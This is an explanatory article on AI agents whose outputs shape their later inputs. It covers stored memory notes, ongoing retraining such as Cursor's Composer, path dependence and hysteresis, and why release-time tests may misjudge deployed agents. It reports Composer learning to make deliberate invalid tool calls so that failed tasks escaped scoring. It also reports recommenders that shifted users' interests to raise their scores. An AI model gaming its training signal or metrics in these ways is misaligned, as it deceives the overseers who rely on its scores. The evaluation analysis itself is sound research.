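# Predicting AI Agents Whose Outputs Feed Back into Their Own Future Inputs

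## What does it mean for an AI agent to shape its own future inputs?

An AI agent is a software system that uses a trained model to act outside itself, for instance by editing files, searching the web or answering customers. Many agents save material from one task and read it in a later one, so some of their input is their own earlier output. For example, a coding assistant might write a note on Monday and follow it on Friday.

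Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shapes its own future inputs by default. Suppose it installs a JavaScript package with npm on Monday, and the programmer objects that the team uses a different installer, pnpm. The agent saves the note "always use pnpm, not npm" to a text file on the programmer's machine. Each new session starts without the earlier conversation, but the software loads the start of that file (up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes), according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. When the programmer asks for a charting library on Friday without mentioning an installer, the agent installs it with pnpm. The note makes this likely but not certain, because the software gives it to the model as context and does not enforce it as a setting. Claude Code does not share these notes between machines, so on a colleague's laptop the agent may well use npm again.

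### State and update

The large language model inside such an agent is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns probabilities for the text that comes next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine those probabilities. The agent is the model together with the software that passes it inputs and carries out its actions. The model's context window holds the text it can take into account at one time, including the user's requests, the model's own replies and whatever its tools have returned. A session is the interaction within one context window, and a new window starts a new session. The agent's state is everything it carries forward that affects its next output: the current context, stored notes, tools it has made, and the weights.

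Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, give this a compact notation. Write z for the state and x for the input that has just arrived. The agent then draws its output y from the distribution

p(y | z, x),

which reads "the probability of y, given z and x". After each turn an update rule, here called f, makes a new state out of the old state, the input, the output and any feedback r, such as a user's correction or a failed test:

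zₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, xₜ, yₜ, rₜ).

In the installer example, let x be the request "add a charting library". With invented figures, the probability of a pnpm command might be 0.1 under Monday's state and 0.95 under Friday's, for the same x. The output yₜ helps determine zₜ₊₁, so what the agent does at one turn affects the probabilities of what it does at the next.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies nearly the same rule once per task instead of once per turn. It divides the changeable part of an agent into model, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of steps or sub-agents the work passes through). The rule takes the whole record of a finished task, plus feedback, and may rewrite any of the four.

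In a frozen system z never changes. The same input produces the same distribution over replies in every session and for every user, though individual replies may differ because the system samples them at random. Whether something counts as frozen depends on where one draws its boundary. The model in Claude Code has the same weights on Friday as on Monday and receives the note as input text, so the model is frozen, but the agent is not, because it includes the file. Developers use this difference deliberately. *Learning on the Job* (2026) combines a fixed-weight model with an external memory so that the agent can learn from its work without the expense of retraining or the new round of safety testing that each change of weights would require.

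### Four levels of adaptation

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by what the update rule can change and how long the change lasts. The lowest category is the frozen system, which treats each query on its own. The first message of a "temporary chat" in ChatGPT comes close. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, such a chat uses no stored memories, and the company does not train on it. The user is therefore talking to what is nearly a fresh instance, a copy of the agent with no history beyond what it was released with.

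At the second message, the same chat moves up a level, to in-context adaptation, because the first exchange is now in the context window and the model's reply depends on it. A coding agent adapts in the same way when it runs a command, reads the error and avoids that command for the rest of the session. The model's weights don't change, and nothing carries over after the session ends. Nearly all chat applications and agent frameworks work like this, whatever else they add.

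Storage-based adaptation gives the agent a store it can write to, such as Claude Code's notes or ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* recounts the history of ChatGPT's memory. In the first version, from April 2024, the model saved things only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through past chats and compiles memories without being asked, so the update rule f can run between sessions. The version OpenAI began to roll out in June 2026 also revises stored memories. For example, after the trip, it updates a memory that the user is going to Singapore to say that the user went. Users can inspect and correct a summary of these memories. WAM's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026) reports that Google gave its Gemini assistant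 a similar summary page in November 2026.

An agent can store tools and strategies as well as facts about a user. Shao and colleagues studied agents that write a small program for one task and keep it as a tool for later ones. They also studied a coding agent that saves strategies drawn from its past attempts and reads them before new work.

At the parameter-based level, the update changes the agent's weights or architecture. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe modifying weights after deployment as a subject of research, but one form of it is already in commercial use. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' responses to Composer's work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the cycle. Cursor serves the current version to users and collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process)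 from their interactions. It then turns the users' responses into reward signals, uses these to adjust all the weights, tests the new version, and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor had earlier done the same with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as the user types and handles over 400 million requests a day. According to Inc. Russia, by November 2026 a startup called Trajectory was selling this kind of retraining to other firms, including the legal-software company Harvey.

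An early fault in Composer's training illustrates the loop. Composer acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. An invalid call on a task that Composer would probably have failed therefore prevented a bad score, so training made deliberate invalid calls more common. The model's outputs affected which data it would learn from next. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

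Composer is a borderline case for its level. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions released by a provider because they consider these deliberate one-off acts. That could exclude Composer, since Cursor's engineers run the pipeline and test each version. But usage drives its updates, and they arrive within hours rather than every few months like named releases.

Research systems give the model more control over the process. Shao and colleagues examined models trained with Absolute-Zero, in which a single model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them, and trains on the results. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes two more systems. SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues presented in 2025, has a model write its own training data and then train on it. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues had a model with 27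 billion weights edit some of those weights directly, without training. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, every session started from the original weights, so the edits could not build on one another from one session to the next.

The levels can occur in any combination, and the upper two can be private or shared. A note on one laptop changes one copy of Claude Code, while new weights for Composer reach everyone Cursor serves them to, so a fresh instance of Composer on Friday differs from one on Monday, even for a person who has never used it. When the state is private, copies that were identical at release meet different users, tasks and tool results, and each follows its own trajectory, the sequence of states and behaviours of one deployed copy. How far these trajectories diverge, and whether they converge again, depends on path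 dependence and hysteresis, the ways early events can continue to determine later behaviour.

### Where the next input comes from

The update rule describes only the agent's side of the exchange. The next input xₜ₊₁ comes from outside, and the agent's influence over it varies widely. Pacchiardi and colleagues adopt a distinction from reinforcement learning (training by reward).

Sometimes an agent's outputs do not affect what the world sends it next. Suppose an agent is sorting a backlog of complaints that customers wrote last month. Its label for the tenth letter cannot change the text of the eleventh, so xₜ₊₁ does not depend on any of the agent's outputs. The agent may still have a trajectory, because it can write a note after the tenth letter and use it when reading the eleventh.

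More often, the agent's surroundings react to its output, so the probabilities for xₜ₊₁ depend on yₜ. For example, a customer who gets a curt reply writes back annoyed, or a programmer who dislikes an edit undoes it and asks again. Developers find these reactions the hardest part of the surroundings to simulate in advance. Jackson and colleagues remark that it is much easier to simulate the computer on which Composer runs its commands than the person who directs it, and that this is why training on real users is attractive.

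An agent can also choose its next input. When a coding agent asks to open one file rather than another, the request is its output and the file's contents, which the environment supplies, are its next input. Web searches and all other tool calls that return something work the same way. A self-training system can also choose what it practises on. SEAgent, a computer-use agent that Shao and colleagues tested, identifies its recent failures and generates increasingly difficult tasks around them.

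A single afternoon's work usually mixes all of these. The agent has no influence on the user's first request. It then asks for the next twenty inputs, which are files and test results, and the user comes back with a complaint about what it did. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the term "feedback loop" when outputs return through the world, either because the world reacts to them or because the agent chooses what to see next. The term fits the agent's own storage equally well, since the agent produced the note about pnpm and the model later receives it as input.

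### What a test at release consists of

Most tests that developers run before releasing a model are snapshot evaluations, which examine the agent as it is at one moment. Developers themselves use the word "snapshot." Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September 2026, explains that the company takes snapshots of a model at various points in training and reports results from the final ones unless it says otherwise.

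The tests vary. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring, and the card reports dozens, from software engineering to organic chemistry. In red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke a failure. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests, both singly and over several turns of conversation, and planted hostile instructions in material the model would read while working. In agent tasks, the model uses tools over many steps, and an automated audit looks for deception and other misconduct. Outside organisations ran some tests of their own. The card also draws on monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic, which recorded behaviour in real work and so goes beyond a strict snapshot test.

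OpenAI prepared for GPT-6 Astra, also from September 2026, in a similar way. According to the OpenAI system card, the company used difficult requests from real traffic and human red-teamers. It also tested the model against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing, and ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent Codex.

An agent task can be long, and the agent responds to the results of its own actions within it, but resetting the agent between trials makes the task a snapshot test. In the standard procedure for τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work, every trial starts from the same state, z₀, with no memory of earlier trials, so the agent cannot learn from one trial to the next. To study such learning, *Learning on the Job* changed this procedure by keeping a memory store, initially empty, active through all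 four trials of a task.

Developers apply their test results to every session customers will have with the model. Anthropic judged from its tests that Fable 5.1 could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It therefore released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that such conclusions assume a result on the released version describes the deployed system for every user until the developer or a user deliberately changes it. For a frozen system, this reasoning is sound as far as the state goes, because the tester and every later user sample from the same distribution, p(y | z₀, x). The only remaining concern is whether the tester's inputs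 resemble the users' inputs.

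## How can small early events decide how a feedback loop turns out?

When an agent's outputs affect its later inputs, an accident on the first day can still matter months later. In the installer example, a busier programmer might not have objected to npm on Monday, and Claude Code would have had no note to follow on Friday. The effects of such accidents fade in some feedback loops and persist or even grow in others. Mathematicians and economists have worked out the differences using models small enough to follow by hand.

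Two simpler patterns are useful for comparison. In simple randomness, such as tosses of a fair coin, each event is independent of the last and chance variations average out. In steady drift, every copy of a system changes in the same direction at the same rate, so watching one copy is enough to predict the others.

### Path dependence

An urn starts with one black ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. The model is named after George Pólya, who published it with F. Eggenberger in 1923. Each draw is like an agent's output because it changes the urn's contents, which set the probabilities for the next draw.

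The chance of drawing black, black, white is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The chance of white, black, black is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, and the remaining order has the same chance. So the probability of two blacks in three draws is 3/12, or 1/4. The same arithmetic gives 1/4 for no blacks, for one and for three. In general, after n draws, every number of blacks from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1). The share of black balls settles in every run, but the value it settles at is uniformly distributed on [0,1], so a final share between 10% and 20% is as likely as one between 50% and 60%.

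Early draws influence the final share of black balls the most. If the first ball is black, the urn holds two blacks and one white, and the expected final share rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. After 100 evenly split draws, the urn holds 51 balls of each colour, and another black draw raises the expected final share only from 0.5 to 0.505. By then the final share has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so it will most likely end up between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas at the start it could have been anything.

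With a fair coin, the share of heads also settles down, but at one half in every run. Someone who watches a single urn stay near 80% black for thousands of draws can safely predict that this urn will remain there, but learns almost nothing about the next urn. There is also no drift to extrapolate, because when the share of black balls is s, the next ball is black with probability s, so the expected change in the share is zero.

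An investigator cannot tell from records of behaviour alone that this process has taken place. As Franchini (2025) explains in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, the colours follow exactly the same probabilities as if someone had picked a bias at random once and then repeatedly tossed a coin with that bias. Logs from a hundred urns therefore look just like logs from a hundred coins whose biases differed from the start. To tell the two cases apart, the investigator has to restart several copies from the same state and see whether they diverge.

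W. Brian Arthur brought this kind of process into economics. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he considers two technologies, A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but a big enough lead for either technology outweighs a buyer's own preference. In Arthur's model, the lead follows a random walk between two absorbing barriers. Once it reaches either barrier, every later buyer chooses the leading technology, which economists call lock-in.

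The order of events matters even when the events are the same. Suppose a lead of three is enough for lock-in, and six buyers arrive, three who prefer A and three who prefer B. If the three who prefer A come first, A leads by three and is locked in, so the other three choose it too. If the two kinds alternate, each product gets three buyers and neither is locked in. When the first buyer chooses A, A's chance of eventually winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

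Arthur (1983) had explained small events more carefully in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. He imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Everyone will end up on one side, but which side might depend on a dog that runs into the road. He defines small events as those outside the observer's knowledge. When buyers choose between two competing technologies, an observer who knew every buyer's preferences and every payoff exactly, but not the order in which buyers arrive, still could not forecast the market shares. This result requires increasing returns, where adoption makes a technology more valuable. If adoption leaves the technologies' value unchanged or lowers it, each one's share tends to one half whatever the order.

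### Adding an outside source

A small change to the Pólya urn removes its path dependence. Let a fraction ε of the new balls come from a fixed outside source, which supplies black with probability q, while the rest follow Pólya's rule. The next ball is then black with probability

εq + (1 − ε)s.

If the urn holds N balls, the expected change in the share is ε(q − s)/(N + 1). This is positive when s is below q and negative when s is above it, so every run now converges to q, whatever happened early on. When a model is trained partly on its own output, fresh data from people can act as such a source.

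However, convergence can be extremely slow. By Franchini's formula for rules of this type, the gap between s and q shrinks in proportion to N^(−ε). To halve the gap, the urn must grow fourfold if half the balls come from outside, but about a millionfold if only 5% do. An urn that starts with 102 balls and a 5% outside source still has, on average, 63% of its original gap when it holds a million balls. Its history will eventually stop mattering, but for practical purposes the urn behaves much like Pólya's original.

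Franchini applies the same mathematics to a growing memory in which some stored items are wrong. In one illustration, the next item is wrong with probability 0.08 + 0.75s, where s is the share of stored items that are already wrong. The memory tends towards 32% wrong items, and it must grow sixteenfold to halve its distance from that level. If 18 of the first 20 items are wrong, the expected share is still about 61% when the memory holds 320 items. A filter that admits 20% of wrong items and 90% of correct ones lowers the long-run level from 32% to about 2%, and also changes how fast the memory approaches it. Franchini acknowledges that whether a real agent's memory follows such a rule is a separate question. The rule assumes that the chance of a new error depends only on the share of stored items that are wrong, and not on which items they are or how often the agent reads them.

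### Hysteresis

The urn needs chance to produce different outcomes. Hysteresis can occur without any. A standard model is the equation

dx/dt = h + x − x³,

where dx/dt is the rate at which the state x changes and h is a condition that someone sets from outside. For concreteness, let x measure how informal an agent's replies are, with negative values for formal ones, and let h measure how informal its user is. The equation is a textbook model and not a fit to any agent. The term x is the feedback: an informal state becomes more informal, and a formal one more formal. The term −x³ keeps the state from growing without limit.

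The state x comes to rest where the right-hand side is zero, which means h = x³ − x. When h = 0, the resting points are −1, 0 and 1. The points −1 and 1 are stable, but 0 is unstable because even the slightest push moves the state away from it. If the state starts at −1 and h increases slowly, the resting point rises until it reaches x = −1/√3, about −0.577, where h is 2/(3√3), about 0.385. Above that value of h, the lower resting point no longer exists, and the state jumps to about 1.155.

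After the jump, the state falls back only when h drops to −0.385, where the upper resting point disappears. Lowering h just below 0.385 is not enough to reverse the jump. The table lists the resting state at several values of h as h rises and then falls.

| h | x while h rises | x while h falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.2 | −1.09 | 0.88 |
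| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 |

At h = 0, someone who knows the equation and the current value of h exactly still needs to know the past values of h to tell whether x is −1 or 1. This dependence on history differs from drift because the state stays where it is while h is constant, and from the lock-in in Arthur's model because a strong enough push the other way reverses it.

Random disturbances eventually erase the effect of such a history. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) simulates this equation with h = 0 and added noise, and the state stays near −1 or 1 for long periods between quick hops. A formula that the physicist Hendrik Kramers derived in 1940 gives the average time between hops as about 290 time units at a noise intensity of 0.06 and about 18,500 at 0.03. A modest difference in noise can therefore determine whether the past still matters over the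 period of interest.

A system that is only slow to respond can look as if it has hysteresis. A heavy oven lags behind its dial during both heating and cooling, so its temperature at a given setting depends on whether the dial is turning up or down. The gap between the heating and cooling curves shrinks as the dial turns more slowly, but the gap caused by the kind of hysteresis in the equation remains however slowly h changes.

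*When Regulation Has Memory* (Ziegler, 2026) reports a simulation of an agent that random disturbances keep disrupting. The agent consists of a vector of 16 complex numbers and a controller that adjusts its own gain, which is the strength of its corrections. Over 30,000 steps, Ziegler raised the controller's target for the agent's internal uncertainty from 0.15 to 0.45 and then lowered it again, without resetting anything in between. At the same target, the gain was mostly lower on the way back than on the way out. This pattern held on average over 30 pairs of runs and appeared in eight of nine combinations of starting gain and disturbance strength. It almost vanished in the ninth, which had the lowest starting gain and the strongest disturbance.

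The experiment illustrates well how to look for hysteresis by changing a condition, changing it back without a reset, and comparing the two branches. But Ziegler ran the ramp at only one speed, and the controller changes its gain in small increments, so some or all of the difference between the branches may be lag. The simulation also contains no language model and gives the agent no outside task, so evidence about language models has to come from experiments on actual conversations.

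### Several attractors

At h = 0, the states −1 and 1 in the equation above are attractors, meaning that a system that starts near one of them moves toward it and stays there. Negative starting values form the basin of −1, and positive ones form the basin of 1. A small disturbance matters most near zero, the boundary between the basins. Adding 0.02 to a state of −0.01 makes the system settle at 1 instead of −1, while adding it to a state of 0.5 has no lasting effect.

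In 1982, John Hopfield described a network that uses attractors as memories. A network of six units, each either +1 or −1, can store one pattern of six values in the strengths of its connections. At each step, one unit takes the value that the other five favour according to those connections. If at least four units match the pattern at the start, the network corrects the rest. If at most two match, it moves to the opposite of the pattern, which is a second attractor. Of the 64 possible starting states, 22 lead to the pattern and 22 to its opposite.

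In the other 20 states, three units match the stored pattern and three don't, so the outcome depends on which unit updates first. If that unit matches, most of the others don't, so it flips. That leaves only two matches, and the network goes to the opposite pattern. If the first unit doesn't match, it flips into agreement and the network recovers the stored pattern. The first update therefore decides the final values of all six units, though for most starting states the order of updates makes no difference.

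A slight change in how strongly people or agents follow one another can also replace a single attractor with several. Franchini describes a market in which each new customer asks three earlier customers, chosen at random, which of two products they bought. The customer follows the majority with probability p and otherwise buys the other product. When p is below 5/6, the market shares always tend to one half. Above 5/6, the even split becomes unstable and two attractors appear. At p = 7/8, one product ends up with about 79% of the market and the other with 21%, and early purchases decide which product leads. Unlike the Pólya urn, which can settle at any share, this market has only two possible outcomes, so a forecaster can list both even without knowing which will occur.

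Not every loop with positive feedback has several attractors. If popularity raises the chance of another sale, but never by enough to sustain a lead, the lead shrinks. An option's share tends to rise or fall depending on whether the chance that the next buyer chooses it is above or below that share. For example, an option with 70% of sales keeps that share only if at least 70% of new buyers choose it. Franchini cites experiments by Arnout van de Rijt with human participants, in which an initially popular but less appealing option could lose its advantage.

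### Sensitivity to starting conditions

In some systems, small differences keep growing even though no copy of the system ever settles on one value. One example is a rule that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part. Starting from 0.300, the sequence runs 0.600, 0.200, 0.400, 0.800. Starting from 0.301, it runs 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816. The values are still close after four steps, but after eight they are 0.800 and 0.056. The rule involves no chance, so this gap comes entirely from the initial difference of 0.001.

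The Lyapunov exponent, Λ, measures how fast such differences grow. If two trajectories start a tiny distance δ apart, the distance after K steps is roughly δe^(ΛK), for as long as it remains small. It reaches size 1, which here means the full range of the system, after about

log(1/δ)/Λ

steps, with natural logarithms. Beyond this horizon a forecast from the starting state is no better than a guess. For the doubling rule Λ is log 2, about 0.69. An error of one thousandth gives a horizon of 10 steps, and an error of one millionth a horizon of 20. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely therefore gains only ten steps. If Λ were 0.01, the same errors would give horizons of about 690 and 1,380 steps. When Λ is negative, nearby trajectories converge instead, which mathematicians call contraction.

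The classical exponent averages growth over infinite time for infinitely small differences. Stein and Raidl (2026) point out in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that a difference of ordinary size may grow much faster over a short period. Their example of sensitivity is a ball on the ridge of a roof, where a tiny displacement determines which side it rolls down. For this reason, they don't require a positive exponent to call a system sensitive. Farid uses a finite-time version of the exponent, which measures growth over a stated number of steps and suits processes that run for a limited time.

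*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Scott Page's commentary on Arthur's article, distinguishes sensitivity from path dependence, which are easy to confuse. The distinction affects what one can forecast. Under the doubling rule, almost every starting point gives a sequence that spends half its time below 0.5. A forecaster cannot say where a copy will be after 50 steps but can predict its long-run average well. In the Pólya urn, the future of one copy is easy to predict after a few hundred draws, but the long-run average differs from copy to copy. A test of average behaviour on a few copies could therefore succeed for the sensitive doubling rule but fail for the path-dependent urn.

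### What researchers have measured in language models

Farid's November 2026 review covers fifteen concepts from dynamical systems and records whether researchers have proved, measured or only conjectured each one in language models. It treats training, text generation, and the passage of a single input through a model's layers as three separate processes. Text generation is the feedback loop, because each token the model produces becomes part of its next input.

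The best-documented attractors in generation are repetition loops, where a model keeps writing the same phrase. Farid gave 40 prompts to each of two small, older models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, and always took the most probable next token. For each model, 37 of the 40 prompts ended in a loop. The loops also became harder to leave as they went on. During the second repetition, at the point in the cycle where GPT-2 was most likely to break off, the best alternative token was typically about 70% as probable as the repeated one. By the sixth repetition it was only about 10% as probable, and after that the effect levelled off. The model's own output had strengthened the tendency that produced it, much as each draw from the urn adds a ball of the same colour.

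Chance can prevent these loops. Farid had GPT-2 choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. At a low temperature, a setting that keeps the choices close to the most likely tokens, 68% of texts ended in a loop. At a temperature of 0.9 or more, none did. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, never looped exactly, but at a low temperature it kept rephrasing the same step, and 13 of its 18 attempts at mathematics problems reached the length limit. These results measure single texts from small models, so they don't give rates for a current agent with months of notes.

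The evidence for the other properties is thinner. Farid lists as a conjecture the idea that prompts fall into basins, some of which lead to loops. Hysteresis is not among the fifteen concepts. The review marks the divergence of nearby generations as measured, citing two studies from 2026. Jaca and colleagues found sensitive dependence in the internal states of models as they reasoned step by step. Jones found positive Lyapunov exponents, but in a modified system that feeds back an average over possible next tokens instead of one chosen token. Farid states that the exponent for ordinary text generation remains unmeasured and lists it as an open problem. Without that exponent, a developer cannot calculate how many steps ahead a forecast of an agent's text would hold, even one who knew the agent's starting state exactly.

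## Why does a test at release say less about such an agent?

A developer can forecast an agent's behaviour without calculating its path, usually by running the agent many times before release, counting the failures and expecting about the same rate afterwards. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the failure rate in the test. A model that fails in 0.1% of tests should fail about 1,000 times in a million queries.

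A test without any failures supports a forecast too. Suppose a tester starts 1,000 fresh instances, gives each one task and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how emergency doctors use the rule for events they have not yet observed.

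The step from such a result to the experience of users rests on three premises:

1. The agent's state in use resembles its state in the test.
2. The inputs it receives in use resemble the inputs in the test.
3. Failures are independent, so one failure makes another neither more nor less likely.

If the first two conditions hold, the failure rate in use should be close to the rate in the test. The expected total number of failures does not depend on independence, but without it 1,000 tests may amount to far fewer separate pieces of evidence. Independence also affects how failures are spread, for example whether a thousand customers have one each or ten customers have a hundred each.

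*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) states such premises formally. It gives developers a rule for when to stop testing, based on the chance that the next session will bring a new kind of failure. The basic guarantee assumes that test inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the same one that users will supply. Under that assumption, the chance of a new kind of failure can only fall as testing goes on, so an upper bound on it remains valid with further testing. Li and colleagues write that the problem would be "hopeless" if the failure rate could change arbitrarily between draws, because past draws would give no information about the next one. Even when every premise holds, the chance of a new kind of failure can fall slowly. It fell only from about 15% to just below 10% when Li and colleagues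 sampled 3,000 times from a collection of real coding sessions.

### Which loops break which premises

Each message in a long conversation changes the agent's state, so a test of first replies covers only the first of many states. Early errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so the assumption that failures are independent may hold better for them.

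Stored notes carry a changed state into later sessions, and a bad note can cause the same failure in every session that reads it. Developers usually keep test results current by freezing the model, controlling versions and retesting after defined changes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that persistent memory undermines these methods. For instance, when Claude Code saves its note about pnpm, its version number stays the same and nothing prompts a new test.

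Retraining an agent on its own output changes the weights for everyone who uses the new version, so failures also become linked across customers. Cursor tests each new version of Composer, but the tested weights match the deployed ones only until the next update.

A test at release relies on the test inputs resembling those the agent will receive in use. When an agent's outputs affect the outside world, they can change its later inputs so that this no longer holds. For example, a curt customer-service agent will face more annoyed customers than its testers' scripts contained, because its replies annoy them. This happens even if the agent remembers none of them.

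### A worked example

Suppose each customer has a private copy of an agent. At the end of every session, each copy in the good state has a 0.5% chance of saving a note that tips it permanently into a bad state. A copy never fails in the good state but fails in 10% of its sessions in the bad state. These figures are invented.

The chance that a copy has not tipped after n sessions is 0.995ⁿ. After 200 sessions this is about 37%, so about 63% of copies have tipped. Half have tipped by session 139.

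The tester runs one session on each of 1,000 fresh copies before release. None fail, because a copy cannot tip until its first session is over, and the tester reports a failure rate below 0.3%. If 1,000 customers then use the agent for 200 sessions each, that rate implies fewer than about 600 failures in 200,000 sessions, but the expected number is about 7,300. More than a third of the customers never see a failure, while those whose copies tip see an average of between 11 and 12 each.

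The 0.3% bound is still correct for first sessions, but it does not apply to later ones. About five of the 1,000 test copies will have saved a bad note by the time the tester deletes them, so a tester who read the notes might have found the problem. Running a second session on every copy would have only a 39% chance of producing at least one failure.

The result depends heavily on whether tipped copies can recover, for example because a user deletes the bad note or the agent overwrites it. If a tipped copy returns to the good state with probability r per session, the share of copies in the bad state approaches 0.005/(0.005 + r).

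| Chance of recovery per session | In the bad state after 200 sessions | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 43% | 50% |
| 1% | 32% | 33% |
| 5% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% |

Without recovery, every copy eventually enters the bad state and stays there. With a 5% chance of recovery per session, about 0.9% of sessions still fail in the long run, three times the tester's bound of 0.3%. The failure rate drops below that bound only when the chance of recovery exceeds about 16%. A release test can therefore be a good guide to an agent that changes its own state, if the agent recovers quickly.

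The assumption of one constant rate matters just as much. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord applied the same kind of model to long tasks. Under that model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's work. Ord later concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that this decline can appear when tasks differ in difficulty, even if the risk within each task is constant.

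Copies of an agent can differ in the same way. Suppose one copy in ten has a 5% chance of tipping per session and the others have none, perhaps because only some customers do work that leads to bad notes. The average chance in the first session is still 0.5%, but after 200 sessions only 10% of copies have tipped, instead of 63%. So even a tester who measured the first-session rate exactly could not forecast what share would tip later without knowing how much the copies differ.

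Real agents' success rates on long tasks can be lower or higher than the constant-rate model predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. With a constant error rate and independent errors, it would have completed 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22.2%. The paper attributes the gap to agents persisting in their mistakes. However, across all ten models tested, average success on the longer tasks was 50.5%, higher than the 34% that the same calculation gives from their average short-task score.

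### Shift from outside and shift the agent causes

Inputs in use can differ from inputs in a test. A change in inputs over time is usually called distribution shift, and much of it has nothing to do with the system under test. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash-prediction system that learns from summer data and is then used on snowy roads. The paper contrasts this with auto-induced shift, which the system's own behaviour causes. A collision alarm that works well prevents the crashes it predicts, so later data contain fewer of them.

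As the alarm shows, auto-induced shift can be desirable, but it can also make a system look better than it is. If developers score a news recommender on how well it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. In simulations, Krueger and colleagues added an outer training process that kept the best-scoring recommenders. These recommenders changed users' interests earlier, faster and further than recommenders trained without that process. A steady or rising score after release is therefore weak evidence that the inputs still resemble those in the test.

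The maker of the crash predictor can collect winter data before release, and the same data will work for any other crash predictor. But data on a shift that an agent causes depend on the agent. Logs from its predecessor contain users' replies to the predecessor, not to the new agent, and even two copies of the new agent may influence their users in different ways.

Li and colleagues show how to correct for a known difference between test inputs and real ones. The tester weights each newly discovered failure by P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is how common that input is in use and Q(x) is how common it is in the test. The correction works only if the tester knows this ratio and it has an upper limit. A test of fresh instances never includes a file of notes from 200 sessions, so Q is zero for that input and reweighting the results cannot make up for its absence.

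### Is an agent with frozen weights just a fixed function?

A defender of release tests could argue that a model with frozen weights is still one fixed function, and that saved notes and earlier messages are just more input to it. On this view, testers can cover such an agent by trying a large enough variety of contexts, including long conversations and full note files, without a theory of how its inputs develop over time.

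This objection is mathematically correct. Moving the notes from the state z to the input x doesn't change the probabilities, and it makes the premise about state part of the premise about inputs. Li and colleagues already allow an "input" to include earlier conversation or the state of the environment. The objection applies to most agents now in use, but not to a system like Composer, whose weights change.

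There is also good evidence for testing before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI tried on four releases of its GPT-5 series. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and compared the rates with those after release. Across 60 comparisons from three of the releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time for disallowed content, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as the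 one before it.

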